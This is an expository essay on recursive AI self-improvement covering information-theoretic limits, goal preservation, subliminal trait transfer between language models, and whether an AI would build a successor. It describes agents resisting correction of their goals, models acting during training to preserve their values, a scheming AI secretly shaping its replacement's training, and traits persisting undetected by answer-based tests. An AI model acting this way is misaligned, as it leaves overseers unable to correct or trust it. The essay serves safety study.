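The information argument concerns the size of a system's shortest description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. In a closed, deterministic chain, three things are enough to describe Aₙ. They are the shortest description of A₀, the shortest description of the number n, and a fixed instruction to run each program, take its output as the next program, and stop after n rounds. Therefore

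K(Aₙ) ≤ K(A₀) + K(n) + O(1),

where O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on n or A₀. A number n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits to describe. For n = 1,000,000 that is roughly 30 bits. After a million generations, the shortest description of the system has grown by no more than the equivalent of four letters of text, apart from the constant.

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney built a formal model with this property. In *A model of RSI*, a September 2008 message to the SL4 mailing list, he announced a "(rather trivial)" program that improved itself recursively. As Yampolskiy describes the model, a goal scores each output, every program prints its successor on request, and each successor does better on the goal. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy concludes that such a chain could gain very little knowledge in practice.

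That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the goal is to print large numbers, and the nth program prints n × t at time t and, on request, prints a copy of itself with n increased by one. The scores rise without limit, but the only new information in each program is the value of n. The example is useless as a model of intelligence, but it shows that a bound on description length is not a bound on performance.

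Yudkowsky makes the same point on a larger scale. A program that simulated an entire universe might need only 500 bits, if the laws of physics are that short. Those bits would generate everything in the universe, including its civilizations and their science. Describing one planet in that universe would take far more bits, because the description would have to include its location. Random noise has the highest complexity but no ability. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, is a practical example. The training program, the random seed and the number of games are enough to describe its network at any stage of training. The network therefore has nearly the same complexity after millions of games as after one, although it plays well only after the longer training.

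Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, linked description length to prediction, an ability that every agent needs. Legg's predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, though nobody may know when it has. Legg allowed unlimited time and data, and considered only sequences that some program can generate.

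For every predictor there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. Each digit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier digits. A program can generate this sequence by running a copy of the predictor and flipping each guess, so the program is barely longer than the predictor. A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more.

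This result means that the description-length bound limits what members of a closed chain can learn. Suppose the chain starts with a program of 10,000 bits. A member that can learn every sequence of up to 11,000 bits needs about 1,000 more bits than the first. Those bits can come only from its generation number, which would have to be nearly 300 digits long.

Another of Legg's theorems shows that this limit matters little in practice. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program can produce the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n + 1) steps, keeps those whose output matches the digits so far, and uses the first of them to predict the next digit. Sequences that defeat all short predictors therefore take exponentially long to generate, and an agent in the physical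 world is unlikely to meet them.

However, the short predictor is too slow to be useful. After 50 digits, it must run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each. At 10^18 steps a second, one guess would take around 160,000 years. A successor mostly needs to add speed, and a fast predictor of the patterns that actually occur need not have a long description.

Legg also proved that, above some level of complexity, a builder cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. This holds in any consistent formal system rich enough to express the claim, and Legg put the level on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the result that a predictor this powerful must be complex. Legg concludes that although very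 powerful predictors exist, finding them must at some point depend on experiment.

### Do all chains end in the same place?

Yampolskiy argues that successful chains would converge. If intelligence has a maximum, different chains would reach it by different routes. Each would then shrink its code to run faster, until all of them had found the smallest program with maximum ability. That program would be a practical version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes ideal decisions but that no computer can run. Yampolskiy adds that the chains would not converge if intelligence has no maximum, if several programs tie for the smallest, or if the systems specialize in different environments.

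The reasoning is doubtful even when those conditions do not apply. Shortening a program often makes it slower, as with Legg's short predictor. No general method finds the shortest program for a given job, so there might be no way to tell whether a chain of successors had reached it.

Engineers know a milder kind of convergence. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimizes other programs and then optimizes its own code. It might become 20 per cent faster on the first pass and 3 per cent faster on the second, then stop improving after a few more passes because it uses the same method each time. A chain of successors would stop improving in this way only if its members never found a new method.

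### Whether a self-improver must understand itself

A system might also be too complex to understand itself, which Yampolskiy calls the Munchausen obstacle. A squirrel, for example, cannot work out how its own brain works. A computer that used all its memory to model itself would have no room left to record the result, and any memory it added would become part of what it had to model.

Von Neumann's machine avoids part of this regress because it uses one tape both as instructions to follow and as text to copy. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, extend the idea from copying to improvement. They use Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, which states that if f is a computable procedure that turns every program into a program, then some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. The theorem lets them construct a program that recovers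 its own source code, simulates itself for at most T steps, scores the result, and prints a modified successor. The limit T matters because an unlimited simulation might never finish.

A chain starting from such a program can provably reach any program. In the proof, the chain counts through every possible string, storing each as data, until the target appears. Reaching a particular 1,000-bit program this way might take around 2^1000 steps. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the chain gets better or that it reaches the target in any useful time.

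Their converse theorem is closer to a limit. Suppose a finite system can compute every possible edit to itself without being given its own code. One such edit is to change nothing, which means printing its entire source. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must hold a description of itself and machinery that expands it, as von Neumann's machine does.

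From this, Zhang and colleagues conjecture an introspection threshold, under which a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it starts with this structure. They judge that current language models fall below the threshold. There is no established evidence that a deployed model can read and control its own weights (the numbers set during training), and the weights are far too large for the amount of text it can process at once. They state that this is an assessment of how the models are built and that the theorems do not prove it.

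The threshold is unlikely to constrain the next few successors, because the theorem concerns the ability to make every possible edit, and improvement requires much less. People built AI systems without a description of their own brains. An AI agent can likewise train a separate successor by writing training code and choosing data, without editing its own weights. If it needs its own code, the company that runs it can give it access to the files. Zhang and colleagues count such a system as dependent on outside support, which matters for a claim about full autonomy but need not slow the chain of successors.

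### What stops self-improvement loops in practice

The loops people have run so far have stalled for more ordinary reasons than Gödel's theorem. Zhang and colleagues review several. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a language model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, levelled off after a few rounds. A 2024 study found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often made their answers worse. Another 2024 study described model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose more and more of the variety in the original data.

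These are limits of particular methods. Later models are much stronger, and a program that checks answers provides a signal that self-criticism does not. Other researchers found in 2024 that model collapse need not occur when developers add synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing the original.

Recent work on information explains more precisely when a system can learn from its own output. In classical information theory, processing data can never add information about the source it came from. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is misleading for learners with limited computing time. A deterministic computation can greatly increase the information available to such a learner by revealing structure that the learner could not have worked out for itself. This is how a program can learn from millions of chess games something that was already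 implicit in the rules.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the same measure to language models that generate their own training tasks. Tasks that are too easy contain nothing new, and those that are too hard look like noise to the current model. The loop continues only while the model produces tasks between these extremes. As the model improves, the tasks must get harder at a matching rate, so the generator and checker must improve too.

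Checking successors gets harder as the chain advances. Yampolskiy observes that a change usually improves some abilities at the expense of others, so a builder has to decide whether a system that is now better at chess but worse at poker has improved overall. Tests for intelligence above the tester's own level are poorly developed. Small errors can also build up unnoticed. If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that its tests miss, a chain has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 generations without one.

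The need for evidence about the world is a separate limit, because no successor can work out how a coin landed if the chain has no evidence about it. Once data D enter from outside, the description-length bound becomes K(Aₙ) ≤ K(A₀) + K(n) + K(D) + O(1). A single camera can supply millions of bits a second, but most of them are of little use to a builder. It may need to know how a new chip behaves or whether a training method still works at a larger scale, and the experiments to find out can take months. A more intelligent builder would need fewer experiments, but it would still need some.

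## The case that a rational agent passes its goals on unchanged

A builder that can make a more capable successor must also decide what the successor will want. Steve Omohundro argues that a rational agent will want its successor to share its goals, whatever those goals are. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk on his paper *The Basic AI Drives*, he gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a malicious suggestion gave the agent the goal of burning books, it would spend its future working against everything it now cares about, so it has a reason to guard against the change.

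The agent uses its present goals to decide whether to change them. Suppose it expects to save 100 books if it keeps its current goal and to burn 100 if it adopts a different one. Its later self would be pleased with the burning, but its present utility function assigns +100 to the first future and −100 to the second, so it keeps its goal. More generally, let U be the agent's present utility function and U′ any other. A successor that maximizes expected U will achieve at least as much expected U as an equally capable successor that maximizes U′. They tie only if the second successor's actions also maximize expected U.

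The argument compares successors that are "equally capable". A large enough gain in ability can outweigh an agent's reason to keep its goals unchanged. Suppose a builder that cares only about saving books can save 100 a year. It could make a successor that is ten times as productive but has a slight interest in maps and gives them a tenth of its effort. That successor would save 900 books a year, so the builder should prefer it to having no successor. The builder would rather make an equally productive successor that cared only about books, but it may not know how.

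The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) restricts it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, because any intelligent agent will revise its subgoals as it learns more. Bostrom considers the motive in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself or move to another machine, so an agent may not mind losing a particular body or program as long as something with its goals carries on.

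An agent that reasons this way is reflectively stable with respect to its goals, though its method of making decisions might still be unstable. Stability does not make the goals good, since an agent that wanted to burn books would protect that goal for the same reason.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. It might also change its goals to influence others. An agent that visibly came to value retaliation for its own sake could deter an attack, and one that came to value keeping its promises could get deals that nobody would otherwise offer it. In these cases the agent still uses its present goals to judge whether the change is worthwhile.

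People preserve their goals less consistently than a rational agent would. Bostrom notes that someone may decide to have a child while expecting to come to value the child in a way they do not now. He suggests that people let their values drift partly because they do not know exactly what those values are.

### Three ways to value the future

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter worked out when the argument holds in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step of their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will use from the next step on, which can be its current one or any other. The environment then responds with a percept, which is what the agent observes. Each step has a score u between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the scores of later steps by increasing powers of a discount factor γ, which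 is less than 1. The value of a future is therefore u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future:

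- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that point.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its own actions as if the rewrite would not affect them.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how the rewritten version will act.

Suppose serious play earns an average of 0.5 per step, and that this average would drop to 0.1 once the agent stopped caring about chess. With γ at 0.9, the agents would value their options as follows.

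| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these choices hold in general. A hedonistic agent can never do better than to rewrite its goal so that every step earns 1, the highest possible score. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving meaningless scores, and could be hard to stop. An ignorant agent has no reason either to change itself or to avoid doing so. It could ruin itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

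The theorem about realistic agents is the formal version of Omohundro's argument. Let π₁ be the agent's original policy, πₜ the policy it is using at step t, and h everything that has happened so far. Let Q₁(h, a) be the expected value of taking action a after h, as scored by the original utility function. If π₁ is optimal, then at every step the agent actually reaches,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

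The current version's choice is thus exactly as good, by the original goals, as the choice the original version would have made.

The proof is by induction over successive versions of the agent. Suppose the version at step t chooses optimally by the original goals. If it picked a next version that would choose badly after some percept, that choice would have lower expected value than reinstating the original policy, because the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability. An optimal agent would not make that choice, so the next version also chooses optimally. Bill Hibbard had proved a narrower result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), about an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. The later theorem covers agents that break ties in any way.

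The ability to self-modify is harmless for only one of these three kinds of agent, the kind that anticipates how a modification would affect its later behaviour and judges the resulting future by its current utility function. Such an agent could still modify itself, for example by rewriting its code to run faster.

"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. If the designers specified that goal wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it, which is one reason corrigibility is hard to achieve. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent would have a reason to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with the agent's inputs. A chess agent that values reward could keep that goal and alter the chessboard program to reward it for losing.

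### How small errors can grow

A realistic agent is safe in this model only if it always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that can fall short of the best achievable value by a small amount ε. Suppose that by step t the agent has turned itself into a version that will lose an amount δ from then on. At step 1, discounting makes this loss look like only γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent can therefore accept the loss as part of its permitted error whenever γ^(t−1) × δ is at most ε. The loss at step t can be as large as

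min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

where the second term is everything the agent could have gained.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent starts within 0.1% of the maximum of 10. The possible loss grows to about 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44, and the full 10 by 66. An agent with the same error that could not modify itself would stay within 0.01 of the maximum throughout. The possible loss grows because discounting makes a disaster in the distant future count as a minor mistake today. An agent that cares more about the future is safer for longer. With γ = 0.999 and an initial error that is again 0.1% of the maximum, the possible loss takes about 6,900 steps to become total.

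Tětek and colleagues also consider an agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong model of the world, or too short a view of the future. Self-modification doesn't make these errors grow, because the agent keeps choosing the best action according to its nearly correct knowledge. If its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step and its discount factor is 0.9, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1.

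This worst-case result shows that keeping the initial error small does not guarantee safety later, but not that a typical agent would drift this far or this fast. It also assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no person corrects it. Even so, it removes the main reassurance the original theorem offered about a chain of successors. Every real builder makes mistakes, and a more capable successor would not necessarily repair them, because if its goals had drifted, it would use its extra ability to pursue the new ones.

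### Whether a learned system has a goal to pass on

These models give every agent a utility function as a separate part, which it can inspect and copy. Omohundro expects advanced systems to end up with such a part even if they start without one. He relies on the expected utility theorem from economics, by which an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing some utility function. An agent that violates these conditions can waste resources. For example, if it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it will spend money driving in circles. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would find and remove such flaws in itself, and would write its goals down clearly so that later versions could not misread them.

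That pressure may be weak. Bostrom points out that if an agent meets nobody who can exploit its inconsistencies, it loses little by keeping them and avoids the effort of removing them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reports that researchers disagree about how far such theorems apply to future AI systems.

The phrase "as if" also makes the theorem less informative than it sounds. Everitt and colleagues note that, for an agent that cannot modify itself, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, namely one that assigns the highest utility to exactly that behaviour. A thermostat or a random number generator can be described this way, but neither has a goal that it could protect or pass on.

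Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on their weights. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) discusses whether such a network might contain a "goal-slot", a place that holds the goal it optimizes for. One reason it gives for doubt is that computation inside a network may be too shallow for the long chains of reasoning needed to search for the best plan. This reason is weaker now that models reason at length in text before they answer, but nobody has shown that they keep their goals in one place.

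A system might still act to protect its goals without storing them separately. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) observes that researchers can now test such predictions on language models that use tools. In some experiments, models have acted during training to keep their existing values.

A builder that wants to pass on its goals may not be able to. If its goals are spread through its weights, it has no short text to copy into a successor with a different design. It would have to teach the successor through training data and rewards, as people do now, and would have the same difficulty checking what the successor had learned.

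### Goals that no longer fit the world

A goal can also stop making sense when an agent's understanding improves. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states it uses to describe the world. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its successor adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental and may not appear in the basic description. The old utility function then assigns no value to the states in the successor's ontology. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

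De Blanc's remedy is to find a map from the new model's states to the old model's states, and another map back, so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. Each new state then takes the value of the old state or states it corresponds to.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor of four cells whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The goal carried over as one would hope, with a value of 1 for the new right-hand end and 0 everywhere else.

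The method would have worked less well for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second cell, the same map would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about one half, and the original goal does not determine whether those values are right. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

This problem does not arise in Everitt's theorem, because its utility functions score sequences of actions and percepts, and every version of the agent has the same possible actions and percepts. The model does not cover a successor with new sensors. Defining the goal only by what the agent observes, such as a reward signal, would avoid some crises. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent that values a signal may try to manipulate it.

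This is a serious gap in the case for goal preservation, because a far more capable successor is likely to understand the world in new terms. Its builder would want it to keep the same goal, but several translations of that goal into the new terms might count as the same, and the builder might not understand those terms well enough to choose among the translations.

### Whether a system can rewrite everything and stay the same

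Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that a system that can rewrite everything about itself cannot reliably preserve its self-description. Perrier represents the system's state as a vector s and its activities as operators, which turn one vector into another. The operator D distinguishes the system's parts, R builds a self-description from those distinctions, and U updates the system.

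Suppose a toy system in state s has two memory slots. D labels whatever is in the first slot "goal" and whatever is in the second "skill", R records the labels, and an update U swaps the contents. If the system describes itself before the update and carries the description along, the result is URs, and the item that began in the first slot keeps the label "goal". If the system describes itself after the update, the result is RUs, and the same item has the label "skill". The two results agree for every state only if the order of U and R makes no difference.

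Perrier calls self-modification weak if some part of the system that defines its identity stays fixed, and strong if updates change even the distinctions the system uses to recognize its parts. In the strong case, apart from special cancellations, the old and new self-descriptions differ for at least some states. Perrier holds that superintelligence, as usually defined, belongs to the strong class because it can adapt without limit. Existing systems do not belong to this class. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, changes part of the framework by which it evaluates itself but leaves the rest in place.

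The algebra is sound, but it doesn't show that such a system would lose its goals. A system may be able to rewrite a part of itself without ever doing so. Everitt's realistic agent, for example, can replace its utility function at every step but has a reason not to make any replacement that would matter. A mismatch between self-descriptions isn't always a loss either, because a system can replace an outdated description.

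Perrier's argument is more persuasive about checking whether a goal has survived an update, which requires a standard that the update did not change. If a system rewrites both its goal and its test for having the same goal, passing the test does not show that the original goal survived.

### Traits that pass from model to model

Experiments on language models show that some traits pass from a builder to its successor even when nobody tries to pass them on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

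The lists contained no words. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter removed the 23 to 38 per cent of the teachers' outputs that broke the required format, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning instead of numbers. It occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same model or from models that behaved alike.

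Part of the explanation is that a network uses many of the same weights for unrelated tasks. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) proposes that when a student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, it adjusts weights that also affect its answers about animals, moving them in the direction the teacher's weights had already moved. In a related result, Cloud and colleagues proved that if both models start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot take the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective.

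The signal is concentrated in a few places in the text. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes earlier work that identified the points where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens (words, parts of words or digits). Training on those points alone preserved the effect, and leaving them out weakened it. In the paper's own data on owl preferences, the five most informative tokens in each sequence accounted for about 67 per cent of the measured difference on average.

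Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Many of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA, using teachers whose trait came from a direct change to their internal activity instead of a prompt.

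*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) largely reconciles these results. It found that transfer is usually absent when all the weights are free to change, but can be strong when low-rank adaptation or explicit penalties restrain the student. More training data also strengthened transfer. So the effect is real, but whether a successor inherits a trait this way depends on how the builder trains it.

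A builder may also train a successor by grading its answers, and grades can pass on the grader's traits too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a preference for one animal scored a student model's work on unrelated tasks. The student picked up the preference in 18 of 48 experimental conditions. The effects were small, and the paper illustrates their size with a shift of about 7 per cent in the relative likelihood of two animal names.

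None of this copies a goal exactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student model may pick up the teacher's traits and other, similar ones, so testing only for the original trait can miss some of what was transferred.

Vo and colleagues followed a trait through ten generations. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 90 examples that expressed a preference for owls. Each of these teachers then generated 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only those made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining sequences, then generated sequences for the next copy, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

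The trait lasted surprisingly well given that no one was trying to preserve it, but it lost nearly four-fifths of its strength. The figures come from three chains, and the researchers chose two of them because their teachers produced many usable sequences. Every generation started from the same original model, so no successor was more capable than its builder. A successor with a new design would be a harder test. Vo and colleagues report that most attempts to pass traits between different models through numbers have failed, though another team succeeded with ordinary language.

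The trait could also persist without showing in a model's answers. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's internal activity had moved from the original model's towards that of the owl-loving teachers. By the tenth generation, the shift was still about 57 per cent of the teachers'. When the researchers removed the standard instruction that precedes every conversation, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but the internal measure stayed positive on every question. Adding the same internal shift to the original model, again without the instruction, made it mention owls in about 19 per cent of its answers. A builder that judged these successors only by their answers without the instruction would have concluded that the preference was gone.

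## The case that a capable AI would decline to build its successor

People worry that an AI more capable than they are will pursue its own goals at their expense. An AI that could build a more capable successor would face the same problem. It would have a reason to build one that shared its goals, since that would help those goals survive, but the successor might not share them. Gans and Salib have both argued that the AI might therefore choose not to build it.

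### Gans's model

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts with an economy in which each agent can take everything that weaker agents own. It then adds an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. The AI has no strength at first but can spend resources to gain some. Suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly along a scale of strength from 0 to 1, and the AI must spend 30s² units to reach strength s. At strength 0.5, it takes 50 units and spends 7.5, which leaves 42.5. At strength 1, it takes all 100 and spends 30, which leaves 70. Extra strength always brings in more resources than it uses, so the AI ends up taking everything.

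This result reverses if we also assume that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. The paper-clip AI would then have to switch on a separate AI whose goal is power. That specialist would spend every resource on becoming stronger, and it would take the paper-clip AI's resources too, because the paper-clip AI has no strength of its own, so no paper clips would get made. The paper-clip AI can make at least some without the specialist, so it leaves the specialist switched off.

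The AI in this model still improves by switching on AIs that research better ways to make paper clips, because Gans assumes that these AIs have no power and that their creator can withhold resources from them. Those assumptions are hard to reconcile with today's general-purpose systems, which do research and also find security holes. A successor that was better at research would probably also be better at taking resources.

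Gans also assumes, less openly, that the AI cannot give the specialist a safe goal, such as handing over any power it takes. He argues that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it would keep gathering power instead of switching itself off. But that problem is specific to one goal, and a better designer might avoid it. The argument depends even more on the assumption that the specialist is separate from the AI. Gans accepts that an AI would go back to taking everything if it could rewrite itself and commit the new version to its original goals. He leaves open whether any AI could do this.

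### Why copying an objective may not copy a goal

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, does not rely on Gans's assumptions. He begins with the usual reasons for thinking advanced AI could endanger people: high intelligence is compatible with any goal, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and it is hard to give an AI the goals one intends. These reasons do not depend on who builds the AI, so they apply equally when the builder is itself an AI. Salib writes of AIs fearing their successors, but his argument requires only that they would act as if they did.

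An AI that copies its training objective into its successor may end up competing with it. The objective is a piece of code, so it seems easier to pass on than people's vague goals, but it may refer to the system that has it. If it gives credit for "paper clips that I make", the successor will get credit only for its own paper clips, and the two systems will compete for metal.

The builder could avoid this problem by having both systems share a single objective, or by retraining itself instead of making a second system. Even then, the successor might learn the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that correlated with its objective during training but differs from it in other settings. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in settings where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys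 as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

Suppose an AI trained on the objective of making paper clips ends up with the goal of bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The successor is better at the objective, but for its builder it is a disaster, because it will use up metal that the builder wants to bend. To prevent this, the builder would have to transfer its own learned goal, which it may be unable to find in its weights.

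Exact copies would have the builder's learned goals because they need no retraining, but Salib argues that they could still be rivals. Training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, so he expects most learned goals to refer to the system that has them. For example, an AI that wants to bend as much metal as possible *itself* would gain a competitor with every copy it made.

This step is less convincing than the one about retraining. An AI trained to get programs working may just want the programs to work, and a copy would serve that goal equally well. The builder could also make copies that delete themselves after one task. Some improvements, such as faster chips or better tools, don't change the weights. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a relatively safe improvement for the AI, but notes that the AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably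 notice. He adds that running much faster could change an AI's priorities.

### Three abilities in six orders

Whether an AI would decline to build its successor depends on three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk that an improved version would have different goals, and aligning that version with its present goals. Salib works through the six orders in which these abilities could arise.

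| Order of arrival | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses until it can align |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can |

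Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because it runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. Most people can follow the argument that AI is risky, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. The abilities also overlap. An AI that sets out to improve itself must already understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue different ones. If most ways of making a capable AI produce a misaligned one, an AI looking for a safe method will probably find several unsafe ones first.

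Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide, because they will understand the danger but be little better than people at removing it. He considers the pause good news, since it would give people a chance to solve alignment first. He is less worried than one might expect about AIs mastering alignment before self-improvement. That would be likely only if alignment were the easier of the two, in which case people, who can already improve AI, would probably solve it soon.

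### When the gamble is worth taking

In Salib's table, an AI either can or cannot align its successor, but a real builder would have some chance of succeeding. Suppose an AI values staying as it is at 10, an aligned successor at 100 and a misaligned one at 0. If p is the probability that the successor is aligned, building has an expected value of 100p, so the AI should build whenever p is above 10 per cent. Even if it were 85 per cent sure that its successor would be misaligned, building would have an expected value of 15 and would still be the better choice.

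More generally, let S be the value of staying the same, A the value of an aligned successor and M the value of a misaligned one, with A the largest and M the smallest. Building is the better choice when

p > (S − M)/(A − M).

If a misaligned successor would be worth −50 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. If a misaligned successor is still worth 0 but the AI is nearly satisfied and values staying as it is at 90, the threshold is 90 per cent. Salib's argument therefore works best for AIs with modest goals. The AIs people fear most want far more than they have, so they have the most reason to risk building a successor.

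Even an ambitious AI might prefer to wait. Suppose p is 30 per cent now, and a year of alignment research would raise it to 80 per cent. Building now is worth 30 and building next year 80, so the AI should wait even though p is well above the 10 per cent threshold.

A rival's progress makes the pause less valuable. Let q be the chance that, during that year, a rival builds a more capable AI that leaves the first one with nothing. Waiting is then worth 80(1 − q). If building at once would prevent this, the AI should do so whenever q is above 62.5 per cent. The same threat lowers the value of never building to only 5 when q is 50 per cent, so a 5 per cent chance of alignment is then enough to justify building.

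The rival may be the AI's own developer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a misaligned AI that is too weak to take control and expects a more capable model to replace it. The replacement might happen to share its goals or reward it for past help, or the AI might secretly influence the replacement's training. Redwood Research doubts that secret influence would usually work, because the AI would have to succeed at alignment where its developer failed, while hiding its work and getting less feedback. The AI might also not have worked out what it wants. If it can't shape its replacement's goals, it shares an interest with people, who might be able to pay it to help make later models safe.

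### Races between builders

Conitzer analyses a race as a game in which two companies or countries each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. If one player starts, that player gets a benefit of 1 and both suffer an expected harm of r. If both start and the harms add up, each gets 1 − 2r.

When r is 1/4, both players start and each gains 1/2. When r is 3/4, each player is still better off starting whatever the other does, but they end up with −1/2 each, when they would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and with these payoffs it arises whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. When r is 3/2, starting harms the player who does it more than it helps them, so neither starts.

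However, the harms from two attempts might not add together. If self-improvement is either always fatal or always harmless, a second attempt adds no danger. With r at 3/2, a player who expects the other to hold off should hold off too. A player who expects the other to start should also start, because that gives −1/2 instead of −3/2. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but once one tenant has lit them, the other's candles add no risk. He finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad outcome, but suggests habit could explain it if both tenants had always lit smaller candles safely.

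In this second game, players who want to hold off need only be confident that the others will too. AIs might gain that confidence more easily than companies or countries. Salib suggests that AIs could show each other their code, that identical copies could predict each other's choices, and that there would be very few AI players at first. He acknowledges that one AI might not be able to understand another's code.

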